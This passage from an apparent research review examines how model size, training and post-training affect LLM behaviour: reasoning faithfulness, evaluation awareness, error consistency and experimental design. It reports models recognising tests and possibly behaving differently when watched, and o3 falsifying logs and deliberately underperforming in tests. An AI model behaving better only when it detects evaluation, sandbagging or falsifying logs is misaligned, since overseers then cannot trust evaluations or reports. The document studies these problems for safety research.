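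*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports contradictory findings on how model size affects faithfulness, but generally better faithfulness in reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. The comparison used only MMLU questions and one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer. Training for reasoning therefore seems to improve faithfulness, but the evidence is too narrow to show that it eliminates unfaithful reasoning.

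### Recognising a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better during tests than in use. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, examined whether the activations of models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters distinguish test contexts from deployment contexts. They used 203 pairs of prompts to find the average difference between a model's activations in the two contexts. They then measured how well this difference, used as a probe, separated test prompts from deployment prompts in a set of 400 others. They scored the probe by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

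Chaudhary and colleagues reported that the score's distance from 0.5 grew with model size along a power law across four model families. But three of those families included only one or two model sizes, and the largest Gemma 3 model did not fit the trend. They also excluded Qwen, whose score did not rise with size, partly because they suspected it had been trained on test data. The power law can't continue indefinitely, since the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5.

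Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used more sizes of Qwen 2.5 and an older Gemma family. The last column shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment:

| Model | Parameters | Probe score (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
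| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

As model size increases, Qwen's probe score rises and falls, while both of Gemma's scores decline. With 400 prompts, the sampling error in accuracy is about 2.5 points, so Gemma's fall from 77 to 51 per cent is too large to be due to chance. Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test prompts. These results count strongly against a universal power law, although three Gemma models are too few to establish a general decline.

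Both studies chose each model's best layer using the same prompts on which they reported its score. This inflates the scores, especially for larger models, which usually have more layers to choose from. A probe also can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. The second- and third-smallest Qwen models had the family's highest probe scores but did no better than guessing when asked.

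Recent models still represent the distinction, regardless of how it changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found probe scores above 0.7 in all six models tested, including Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4.

A training run for OpenAI's o3 provides the clearest evidence that a model can come to recognise tests more often without any change in size. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the main result in September 2025, and OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes it further. During reinforcement learning that rewarded success on capability tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. The training included no alignment tests, and safety training had not yet begun.

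The increase came after pretraining, so no one could have predicted it from a pretraining loss curve alone. Longer reasoning does not fully explain it. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, the model reasoned more often about how others might monitor or grade it, but the length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

Later training had mixed effects. These are the rates at the end of the capabilities training and in the deployed model:

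| Test | Reasoning about monitoring or grading | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The improvement on logs is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may still reason about monitoring without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that OpenAI is working on ways to distinguish these possibilities. Such reasoning appeared in only about 0.03 per cent of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. More recent training runs also showed an increase, but OpenAI has published detailed figures only for o3.

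### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues measured this by giving models each question at least 30 times and dividing the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance as a share of the total error. Consider an invented question whose right answer is A, with each answer scored by its squared distance from the right one:

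| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Half A, half B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row makes the fewest mistakes but has the highest incoherence. Greater incoherence therefore does not mean that a model has become worse.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

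Reasoning length predicted inconsistency better than model size did. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 were all less consistent on questions that required longer reasoning. This is partly because those questions were harder, but Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance without changing the bias. Averaging is easy for an exam question but often impossible for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

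They infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes well beyond the evidence, because most of their tests had a known right answer and left little doubt about what the model should do. They acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate if developers train very capable models on a badly specified objective.

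### Separating size, data and post-training

Comparisons between released assistants rarely show why their behaviour differs. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, self-preservation and other behaviours (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI reported that its reasoning models tended to do best across the evaluations. But the models could also differ in size, pretraining data and post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

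Measuring the effect of size requires base models of several sizes trained on the same text, with a recipe that suits each size. Measuring the effect of data requires models of one size trained on different text, like the C4 models with and without repeats. Researchers can measure the effect of post-training by following one base model through each later stage, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does with Olmo 3, whose developers have released checkpoints from the base model to the reasoning model.

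Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors. For example, extra training helped larger PaLM models reject false sums but made the smallest model accept them all. Detecting such interactions requires training models on each combination of factors. Three sizes, two training sets and three random seeds would take 18 pretraining runs, and applying two post-training recipes to each would produce 36 assistants. Researchers could then measure how much behaviour varies among models with the same pretraining loss.

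Even in a full grid, "the same post-training" can mean the same number of training steps or the same reward, since a larger model may reach a higher reward in the same number of steps. Researchers would have to choose which to hold equal when comparing assistants, and the trend with size could depend on that choice.
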